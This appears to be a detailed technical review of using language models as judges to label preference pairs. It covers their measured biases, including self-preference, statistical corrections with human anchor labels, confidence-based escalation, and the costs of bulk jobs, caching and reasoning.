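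Two judges with the same accuracy can differ widely on these tests. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, each right on 83 percent of the original pairs. Surface changes overturned 11.4 percent of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3 percent of the other's.

Findeis and colleagues found that arena voters like formatting too, which complicates comparing judges with people on arena-style data. A judge that favours bullet points may agree with voters more often because of this bias, so a high agreement rate could partly reflect the bias.

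### Self-preference

Self-preference is the hardest bias to measure, because a good model that picks its own answer may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4 percent of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall, by a wide margin, so that figure alone doesn't show bias.

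One way to avoid this problem is to compare answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday questions. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted the baseline rate at which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when neither was its own.

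LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of such pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent, giving it a self-preference score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3 percent, against a baseline of 42.2 percent, for a score of −0.229. Seven of the 20 models often failed to recognise a clearly better answer, so their scores mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers, four favoured their competitors' answers and three were roughly neutral.

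The method has two weaknesses. First, the outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. Second, three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on only 79.8 percent of a deliberately difficult sample, so many of the "equal" pairs were probably not equal.

Second, the baseline only partly removes general tastes, such as a preference for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues say that it removes them. The designated answer in a baseline pair is arbitrary, so it is no more likely than its rival to have the style that the judge prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would still appear to favour its own answers.

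Ansari and colleagues instead hold the answer fixed and change the judge. For each answer, they subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the seven other judges. A positive score means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did on average. All eight models had positive scores, which averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

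This measure doesn't penalise a model for writing good answers, but it leaves the best model little room to show a bias. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of about 2, so its score could be at most about 1 place. It scored 0.97, almost the maximum.

The models favored their own answers in the main experiment, which hid author names, so removing names from the prompt won't solve the problem. Revealing the names reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Judges seem to reward the style or reasoning they would have produced themselves. The cause hardly matters to a buyer of labels, because the judge's own model gains an advantage either way.

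The advantage may also extend to related models. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own company's two models an average of 1.27 places better than outside judges did, although this average includes each model's own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that the judge favoured the related model in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models.

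The two main studies differ on whether judges favour their own answers. Every model in the medical study did, while several of the capable judges tested by Yang and colleagues were biased against their own. The studies used different models, questions and formats, so both findings may be correct. Neither study has a firm human standard for quality. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the medical answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be right about its own work and the other seven judges wrong.

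### Language bias

Language bias is easier to isolate, because a good translation keeps the content the same. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple-choice exam that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. Seven judges each chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in one of those 14 languages, and were instructed to ignore the language. A judge that is more accurate when the right answer is in English is favouring English.

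Most judges favoured English when the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, which language they favoured depended on the judge. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the language of the question.

Predictability seems to explain only part of a judge's preference for English, the language that most models have seen most often. The researchers measured how predictable the judge found each text and found only a modest correlation with the verdicts, of about 0.3 to 0.4 in size. For low-resource languages such as Yoruba, the language of an answer helped to explain the verdict even after they accounted for predictability.

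Most arena pairs contain two answers in the same language, so a preference for English seldom decides the label, and differences in accuracy between languages matter more. When both answers were in the same language, the seven judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them were close to guessing. Labels in a multilingual dataset will therefore be much noisier for some users than for others, and an overall agreement rate will mostly reflect the common languages.

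### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

Stronger models make fewer plain mistakes as judges. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found kappas ranging from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. There is also good evidence that stronger judges have less length bias.

Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer exactly. They added empty elaboration to some of the answers, regardless of quality, and estimated how much it raised an answer's apparent strength on the Bradley–Terry scale for each of fifteen judges. The increase was between 0.98 and 1.78 for five cheap judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. The cheap judges identified only 50 to 80 percent of the five best answers, while nearly all the frontier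 models identified all five.

A bonus of 1.78 is large enough to reverse a clear result. A plain answer with a lead of 1 in quality should win 73 percent of the time, but against an elaborated rival it would lose about 69 percent. Xu and colleagues prove that more comparisons can't fix this, because the labels converge to quality plus the bonus instead of quality alone.

The evidence on the best judges is limited because Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one set of 30 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bonus of just 0.22 there but one of the strongest length preferences in Soumik's test. Still, the general pattern agrees with JudgeBiasBench, where the strongest general-purpose models lost 10 to 12 percent of their correct verdicts across all the biases tested, while smaller or older ones lost 22 to 35 percent.

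Other biases don't follow this pattern. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown, nearly twice that of Llama 3.3 70B. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's position bias was 8.3 points from neutral, compared with 1.3 points for the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. Xu and colleagues' data suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 would pick the first of two equally good answers about 80 percent of the time.

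Self-preference doesn't shrink with capability either. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's answer quality and its bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best of the 20 at recognising a clearly better answer and also the most biased towards itself. An older DeepSeek model was close to neutral, while its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a bias of +0.226. In the medical study, the weakest of the eight models had the smallest self-preference. A better judge helps with length and plain mistakes, but a buyer still has to check it for style bias and self-preference.

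Price also limits the use of better judges. Xu and colleagues estimate that a frontier judge costs 10 to 100 times as much per comparison as a cheap one. At the list prices Norman and colleagues recorded in April 2026, the input for the example's 100,000 pairs in both orders would cost $60 with GPT-4o-mini and $2,000 with Claude Opus 4.6. For a single job of this size, the stronger judge is probably worth the money, because human labels would cost far more. The price difference matters more for very large jobs. If each of Cao and colleagues' 182.7 million calls had used 2,000 input tokens, the input would have cost about $55,000 with GPT-4o-mini and $1.8 million with Claude Opus 4.6. The people who buy the most labels therefore have the strongest reason to use cheap judges, which have the worst length bias.

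A stronger judge may not exist when the models being compared are the best available. Dorner and colleagues regard this as the hardest case, because a new model may be better than any judge, and the judge can then mark down its correct answers. Human labels can correct this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

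## The case for adding a small set of human labels

A biased judge can still label nearly all the pairs while people label a few hundred as a check, which avoids paying people for every label. These trusted human labels, called anchor labels, can be used to correct the judge's totals. They can also show when the judge is reliable, so that only the doubtful pairs need to go to a person.

### Correcting the totals

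Suppose a judge labels 100,000 comparisons involving one model and gives it 58 percent of the wins. People and the judge then both label another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On these anchor pairs, the judge gives the model 300 wins and people give it 270, so the judge overstates the model's win rate by 6 percentage points. Subtracting 6 points from the judge's 58 percent gives a corrected win rate of 52 percent.

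Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). Dorner and colleagues use it in this form, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0:

corrected win rate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge label) on the anchor set

The second term estimates the judge's bias with its sign reversed. If the anchor pairs are a random sample, this cancels the bias in the first term on average, however inaccurate the judge is.

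People preferred the model's response in 54 percent of the anchor pairs. That estimate is also unbiased, but human labels alone can't correct for chance differences between the anchor sample and the large set. The judge preferred the model's response in 60 percent of the anchor pairs and only 58 percent of the large set, which suggests that the anchor sample happened to be a little easy for the model. PPI uses the judge's labels to adjust for this.

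How much precision this adds depends on how often the judge and people differ:

variance = Var(judge label) / N + Var(human label − judge label) / n

Here N is 100,000 and n is 500, so the first term is close to zero. If the 30-win gap came from 55 wins that only the judge gave the model and 25 that only people gave it, the standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone.

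With a poor judge, the differences between its labels and the human ones vary more than the human labels do, and the correction adds noise. The usual solution is a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain human average. The best weight on PPI is roughly the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge labels, which is 0.69 in the example. That gives a win rate of 52.6 percent with a standard error of 1.6 points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 930 of them, nearly twice the 500 used here.

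### Correcting from the judge's error rates

Another correction starts from two error rates. Sensitivity is how often the judge gives the model a win when people do, and specificity is how often it gives the rival a win when people do. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

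corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 245/270, or 0.91, and specificity is 175/230, or 0.76. The corrected win rate is 51 percent, but its standard error is 2.5 points, which is larger than the standard error from using the human labels alone. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.67 here, and this increases every sampling error by about half.

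The advantage of this formula is that the anchor pairs can have a different mix of wins and losses from the full set. If the model wins unusually often in the anchor set, plain PPI can give a biased estimate, but the two error rates may still be right. Lee and colleagues show that the formula's estimate stays unbiased in this case, provided the judge's errors depend only on which answer deserved to win. They also recommend starting with about ten anchor labels of each kind (wins and losses) as a pilot, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

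With very few human labels, it can be worth accepting a little bias in the estimate to reduce its noise. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the win rate or failure rate jointly with the judge's error rates, which they constrain to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This cut mean squared error by up to about 9 percent against comparable methods, and by up to about 30 percent when they also grouped the data by the judge's confidence.

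### Why each model needs its own anchor labels

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also gave the wrong order, with a corrected gap of 21.8 points. In both cases the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero, so the wrong result looked conclusive.

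The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's; a value of 0 means the verdicts carry no information. Because the formula divides by this quantity, a small mismatch between models can cause a large error.

Separate anchor labels for each model helped only partly. With them, weighted PPI correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points with the two judges, about three times the true gap. In mathematics the models were only 0.3 points apart, and a check for differences in the judge's error rates was inconclusive. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

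Calibrating each model separately makes a leaderboard much more expensive. Fifty models with 500 anchor labels each would need 12,500 labelled pairs, since each pair involves two models. At about $1 a label, the human labels would cost about $12,500, compared with under $1,000 for the judge to label all 100,000 pairs in the running example.

### The factor-of-two limit

The judge's contribution is also limited, however many labels it produces. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of combining random anchor labels with a judge's win-or-lose verdicts can make each human label worth more than

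1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels for the model being assessed. More judge labels bring the estimate closer to this limit but don't raise it, because the uncertainty that remains comes from measuring the judge's bias on a small anchor set.

They also show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's own score, which gives the factor of two. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 exam questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge's ten mistakes are all on the ten wrong answers, so it approves everything and gives the buyer no information,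 despite an agreement rate of 90 percent.

The limit rises if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each human label as useful as four. Arena-style data often doesn't meet the limit's condition either, because the model's score is a win rate, and a model that wins 54 percent of its comparisons scores far below the agreement rate of a decent judge.

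The correlation formula still applies there. If two models are evenly matched and the judge is right equally often about wins and losses, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 65 percent agreement, each human label combined with the judge is worth 1.1 human labels used alone. At 85 percent, the figure for GPT-4 on MT-bench, it is worth almost exactly 2, and at 95 percent it is worth 5.3. The benefit of a judge therefore grows quickly at high agreement rates, but few judges agree with arena voters that often.

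The experiments are consistent with this. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-bench, the best possible factor was below two for all of them, though close to two for some. On the MMLU exam it was often much lower, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 percent less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

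### Passing doubtful pairs upward

A corrected total doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. That matters little for a leaderboard, but a developer who trains on the pairs still has all of the judge's mistakes in the data. Escalation is meant to improve the labels themselves by sending comparisons where the judge has low confidence to a stronger judge or a person.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) begin with about 500 human-labelled pairs and a target, such as 90 percent agreement with people. The judge labels the same pairs and gives each verdict a confidence score. The researchers set a very high confidence threshold, count how often the verdicts scoring above it disagree with the human labels, and then lower the threshold step by step as long as the target still seems safely met.

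The method includes a margin for sampling error when it sets a threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of the 200 pairs above a threshold, the observed rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be 13 percent, so the threshold fails a 10 percent limit. On Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4 as judge and a target of 85 percent agreement with people, thresholds set without the margin met the target in only 54 percent of 1,000 runs. The full method met it in 91 percent, in line with the 90 percent it was designed to achieve.

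The method also needs a sensible measure of confidence. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chat prompts, GPT-4's own probabilities were off by an average of about 22 percentage points, mostly because the model was overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge a few examples of an annotator's choices, ask for its verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. This reduced the average error to 9.5 points.

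Cheap judges can go first. In the main experiments, each pair went to Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, moving on only when a judge's confidence was below its threshold. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the pair got no label. With the 85 percent target on Chatbot Arena, this cascade labelled 63.2 percent of pairs, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5 percent of those labels.

The savings depend on how many annotators the judge simulates. With five, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once on every pair. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still covered 60.9 percent of pairs, so the extra four added very little. When the target was lowered to 80 percent, a cascade with one simulated annotator labelled 77.6 percent of pairs at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 alone labelled every pair and agreed with people on 77.8 percent of them.

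### A guarantee on the average error rate

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less cautious rule, which lets the judge keep more pairs. The method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use past errors to give guarantees about new cases. For a maximum error rate of 10 percent, each correct verdict above the threshold adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the threshold that accepts the most pairs while keeping the total at 1 or more. For example, 210 accepted verdicts can include 20 errors, because 190 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.9 = 1. The test in *Trust or Escalate* would allow only about 15 errors.

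Along with its extra errors, SCOPE has a weaker guarantee than *Trust or Escalate*. SCOPE keeps the error rate below 10 percent on average over possible calibration sets, so a buyer with an unlucky set may get a higher rate. *Trust or Escalate* guarantees that at least 90 percent of calibration sets will give a threshold that meets the target.

The two methods produced these results, with each figure averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data:

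| Method and judge | Data | Target agreement | Pairs labelled | Agreement reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, cascade to GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena | 80% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Jung and colleagues, cascade to GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Badshah and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Chatbot Arena | 90% | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Badshah and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Chatbot Arena | 90% | 58.3% | 90.1% |
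| Badshah and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | MT-bench | 90% | 54.3% | 90.2% |

Coverage falls quickly as the agreement target rises. At 95 percent, Llama 3.1 70B could label only 7.2 percent of the MT-bench pairs. These tests also excluded ties, which are common in arena data and hard for judges to predict.

Sending the remaining pairs to people would no longer be a small expense. If Llama's 58.3 percent coverage held for the example's 100,000 pairs, people would have to label about 41,700 of them, at a cost of roughly $41,700. Human votes are also less reliable on these pairs. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per pair, an average of 90 percent of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the cascade had labelled, but only 82 percent did on those it had left out. A single human vote on a doubtful pair is therefore weak evidence, and it may be better to drop the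 pair or record a tie.

### Confident mistakes

A simple confidence threshold works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. Badshah and colleagues tried accepting every verdict to which the judge gave a probability of at least 90 percent. On Chatbot Arena, Qwen2.5 7B was that confident on 90 percent of pairs and was wrong on 22 percent of those, more than twice the intended error rate.

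Bias is one reason for such mistakes. A judge with a strong position bias might give the first answer a 95 percent chance of being better, whichever answer that is. SCOPE therefore runs the judge on both orders and averages the probabilities. If answer X gets 95 percent when it comes first and 5 percent when it comes second, the average is 50 percent, which correctly marks the comparison as uncertain. The calculation needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

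Swapping the order of the answers can't expose a judge's preference for length or formatting, because the judge favours the same answer both times. Comparing the judge's choices with the human anchor labels does reveal these mistakes, so a threshold calibrated on those labels keeps the total error rate within the limit. But the guarantee, like an agreement rate, doesn't cover how the errors are distributed across models, so buyers who want a ranking also have to correct each model's total.

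Both guarantees also depend on the new pairs resembling the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from one group of models and labelling answers from another. Coverage fell slightly, but the method still met its target more than 90 percent of the time. This is encouraging for a leaderboard that keeps adding models. However, a change in the prompts, or a model whose answers are tailored to the judge's preferences, could cause larger problems.

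Confidence thresholds become less dependable when a judge picks the best of many answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often raising the threshold failed to raise agreement, on a scale where 0 is perfect order and about 0.5 is random. For Qwen2.5 72B on Chatbot Arena data, the score rose from 0.15 with five candidates to 0.37 with twenty. Narrowing the candidates to a shortlist before choosing a winner reduced the score to 0.05 or less at each stage. A threshold tested on pairs may therefore be unsafe for datasets that rank many answers per prompt.

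Choosing which pairs people label also makes the labels unrepresentative. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a plain average of selectively audited cases can remain biased even with unlimited audits. Giving every pair some chance of a human label, and weighting each label by the inverse of that chance, corrects the bias. If people check half of the doubtful pairs and 5 percent of the confident ones, each doubtful label counts twice and each confident one counts 20 times. A buyer who never checks confident verdicts cannot make this correction and would also miss the mistakes among them.

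### How much this saves

The best mix of human and judge labels depends on their prices and on the judge's accuracy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of judged pairs that should also get a human label:

share = √[(judge price / human price) × error / (variance of human labels − error)]

Here "error" is the mean squared difference between the two labels, which for win-or-lose verdicts is the judge's error rate. The variance is 0.25 when the models are evenly matched. If the judge is wrong 15 percent of the time and costs one cent per label, against a dollar for a person, about 12 percent of pairs should get a human label. A budget of $1,000 then buys about 7,500 judge labels and 925 human ones, and gives an estimate about as precise as roughly $1,400 spent on human labels alone. With an error rate near 25 percent,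 the formula gives a result of human labels only, because it gives the judge's verdicts full weight.

The share of human labels can also vary from pair to pair, and be higher where the judge is likely to be wrong. In an experiment on Chatbot Arena data, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 and reached a given precision with about 40 percent of the usual budget. However, the expensive labels were majority votes from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, not human labels, and the cheap judge was a small Gemma model that the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's choices. A model trained to imitate the reference labels should agree with them unusually well, so the result is weak evidence about savings on human labels.

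Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) provide a better guide in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used real human labels and separated the benefit of choosing a good sample from the benefit of correcting the estimate afterwards. They sorted pairs into ten bins by the judge's score, took human labels from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged them without further correction. With a quarter of the pairs labelled, this reduced the mean squared error on Chatbot Arena by 7 percent with a Mistral judge and 14 percent with a Qwen judge. On HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, the reductions were 30 and 38 percent.

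After sorting, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the remaining error by only 1.00 to 5.27 percent across the datasets. On unsorted samples, corrections reduced the error by about 4 to 38 percent. Sorting and correcting mostly use the same information, so a buyer who does one gains little from the other. Sorting is simpler because it requires no fitting.

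Giving more labels to the bins where the judge seemed uncertain was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, nearly halving it in the best case, but raised it by 72 percent in the worst case. In that worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top bin, so the method cut that bin from 25 human labels to five, but people had accepted only 77 percent of those answers. On Chatbot Arena, the method made almost no difference or slightly increased the error.

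The savings on arena data are probably small largely because each pair usually has only a single visitor's vote, and even an excellent judge can't predict the random part of that vote. Dorner and colleagues note that earlier studies of PPI also found modest gains, rarely equivalent to more than 50 percent extra human labels.

### People and models labelling training data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from Skywork AI, combines human and model labelling in a dataset of 40 million preference pairs. People verified a smaller set of labels, which language models used as guidance for selecting and labelling the rest. The company then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of the pairs and reported the best results at the time on seven reward-model benchmarks.

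Here, unlike in PPI, the human labels shape the labels that the models go on to produce. A few careful decisions can therefore affect millions of pairs, and the factor-of-two limit on estimating a win rate doesn't apply. But the finished data has no guaranteed error rate, so developers have to judge the labels by how well the resulting reward models perform, and a benchmark that shares the labellers' biases wouldn't reveal them.

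## Bulk discounts, caching and cheaper judges

Even when people check some of the labels, the judge model still makes most of the comparisons. A buyer can show it one comparison at a time and still cut the bill a great deal, mostly by choosing a cheaper model.

### What judges cost now

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their best widely available models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November, has the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. The small models match too. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, and GPT-6 Luna launched at those prices in September, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). A frontier judge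 therefore costs 80 times as much per token as a small one. (Each company splits text into tokens in its own way, so equal prices don't guarantee equal bills.)

The two judges priced earlier from Norman and colleagues' April list differed in price by a factor of only about 33. Small models have since become much cheaper. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 percent in July, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Within two months, its successor cost half that. The price of OpenAI's best model fell only from $10 to $8 between September and November.

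Older judges can cost more than newer ones. In September, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed a 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens. At that rate, the input for judging the example's 100,000 pairs in both orders would cost $12,000. GPT-4o-mini, the cheap judge in several of the bias studies, was listed at $0.15, more than GPT-6 Luna. Buyers now have little financial reason to use the small judge whose biases researchers have measured best, and they can't assume that a newer one has the same biases.

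### The example, priced

The costs in the table are for labelling the 100,000 pairs, with 2,000 input tokens per call. The frontier judge costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the small judge costs $0.10 and $0.50. A verdict alone takes 5 output tokens, and a verdict with reasoning takes 300 in total. Bulk jobs are half the normal price.

| Judge and output | One order, normal | One order, bulk | Both orders, normal | Both orders, bulk |
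|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, bare verdict | $1,620 | $810 | $3,240 | $1,620 |
| Frontier, reasoning | $2,800 | $1,400 | $5,600 | $2,800 |
| Small, bare verdict | $20.25 | $10.13 | $40.50 | $20.25 |
| Small, reasoning | $35 | $17.50 | $70 | $35 |

The choice of judge can change the cost by a factor of 80. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, the bulk discount halves it, and reasoning raises it by 73 percent. Judging both orders in bulk therefore costs the same as judging one order at the normal price, so a buyer who can wait for bulk results can check for position bias at no extra cost.

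With a small judge, other savings are barely worth making. Five hundred anchor labels at a dollar each would cost about seven times as much as the most expensive small-judge run, so it would make little sense to skip the second order to save $20 or $35.

With a frontier judge, the savings are large enough to matter, although the most expensive run costs only 5.6 cents a pair. The frontier judge costs $2,765 more than the small one for reasoned verdicts in both orders, run in bulk. That money would buy nearly 2,800 human labels, so the frontier judge is worth paying for only if it helps more than a much larger anchor set would. A buyer can also try to remove a cheap judge's biases, which Soumik compared with paying for a frontier model.

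### How a bulk job works

To submit a bulk job, the customer typically prepares a file with one request per line, each containing a complete judging prompt and an identifier. The provider works through the requests when it has spare capacity and returns a file of results. OpenAI promises results within 24 hours, according to *openai api cost calculator*, a third-party guide.

Since November, OpenAI has also sold faster options at smaller discounts, with 30 percent off for completion within two hours and 40 percent off for completion within eight. These options suit a project that labels pairs in selection rounds, because each round has to finish before the next can start. Ten rounds could take ten days as ordinary bulk jobs, but at most 20 hours with the two-hour window. For the frontier judge with reasoning and both orders, the two-hour window would cost $3,920 instead of $2,800.

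In 2025, OpenAI limited each batch file to 50,000 requests and 200 megabytes, and Anthropic limited each batch to 100,000 requests and 256 megabytes. The example would reach the size limit first. A 2,000-token English prompt takes up roughly 8 kilobytes, so a 200-megabyte file holds only about 25,000 prompts, and the example's 200,000 calls would need eight files.

The provider runs each line of a bulk file as a separate request, and the judge model receives only the text on that line. Splitting the work into more files doesn't change the judge's input, so a buyer can choose whatever job size is easiest to check and resend.

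Results can come back in a different order from the requests, so each request's identifier should record both the pair and which answer came first. If a program mixes up the answer order, it will reverse labels without producing an error.

Rows can fail in two ways. Some requests get no reply because they were badly formed or timed out, and the provider reports these as errors. Others get a reply with no usable verdict, perhaps because the judge refused, did not follow the required format or hit the output limit partway through its reasoning. The provider counts these as successes, so the customer's program has to find them. It can then use the row identifiers to resubmit all the failed rows as a smaller job.

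If 1 percent of the example's 200,000 calls fail, about 2 percent of the pairs will lack one of their two verdicts. Dropping those pairs would probably bias the sample, because failures are unlikely to be random. An output limit cuts off long explanations, which are probably more common for long or complicated answers, and refusals cluster around sensitive prompts. Recording the failures as ties would be worse, because it would invent a verdict.

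Safety filters can also change which model does the judging. Anthropic sends many biology and cybersecurity queries from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models, but developers have to set up this fallback. Arena users' questions include these topics, so a job with the fallback switched on could contain labels from two or three judges with different biases. Saving the name of the model that answered each request makes it easy to find the rows that a fallback model labelled.

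### Prompt caching

A provider can also charge less for text it has recently processed. A model processes a prompt by calculating internal values for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store the values for the shared beginning and reuse them for the second prompt, which is called prompt caching. On GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens, or 5 percent of the normal price, and on Claude Fable 5.2 it costs $0.20.

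Caching saves nothing in the example under the 2025 limits, because the 500 tokens of instructions that begin every judging call are too short to cache. Providers cache only beginnings above a minimum length, which in 2025 was 1,024 tokens at OpenAI and between 1,024 and 4,096 at Anthropic, depending on the model. If the instructions could be cached, that would take about $380 off the $1,600 that Astra's input costs when each pair is judged in one order.

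A longer prompt can therefore be cheaper. If the buyer adds 524 tokens of guidance or worked examples to 500 tokens of instructions, the total reaches 1,024. Once cached, the longer instructions cost as much as 51 ordinary tokens, compared with 500 for the shorter version. The extra guidance might also improve the labels.

Swapping the order of the answers limits how much two calls can share. Both calls for a pair begin with the same 800 tokens of instructions and user prompt, then one continues with answer X and the other with answer Y. The remaining 1,200 tokens are the same two answers, but the provider has to process them again because the values the model computes for each answer depend on the text before it.

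OpenAI charges 1.25 times Astra's normal input price to store text for 30 minutes and 2.5 times to store it for 12 hours. The shorter option pays for itself after one reuse and the longer one after two. Storing every prompt in full would be a mistake, because 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens in the example are specific to the pair, and the 25 percent surcharge on them would use up about four fifths of the saving on the instructions.

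Caching is much more useful when a dataset has several answers to each prompt, as Nectar does. Comparing seven answers in both orders takes 42 calls, and each answer comes first in six of them. Those six calls share the instructions, the prompt and the first answer, which total 1,400 tokens at the lengths in the example. Storing that text once and reusing it five times cuts the input cost by a little over half if the six calls run close together. Arena data has only two answers per prompt, so it offers no such saving.

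The bulk and caching discounts generally combine. Anthropic says its caching rates stack with the bulk discount, and one of its rate cards shows cached input for Claude Mythos 5.1 falling from $0.25 to $0.125 per million tokens in a bulk job. OpenAI's September list also has cached rates for bulk jobs on newer models, but none for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Buyers can't control when each request in a bulk job runs, so cached text may expire before it can be reused. In 2025 Anthropic told customers to expect cache hit rates of 30 to 98 percent for bulk requests.

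### Paying for reasoning

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all four models above, so a 400-token explanation costs as much as the 2,000-token prompt, and a longer one is the largest part of the bill.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured what this buys. They tested three small open models from the Qwen 3 family on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and presented each pair in both orders. The judges worked with and without a written reasoning step. The researchers also tried cheaper-looking ways of improving the judges that did not reason. The results for the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, are averages over the benchmark's four categories:

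| Method | Accuracy | Computation, relative to a bare verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three bare verdicts, combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Written scoring guide in the prompt | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer in the prompt | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8 |

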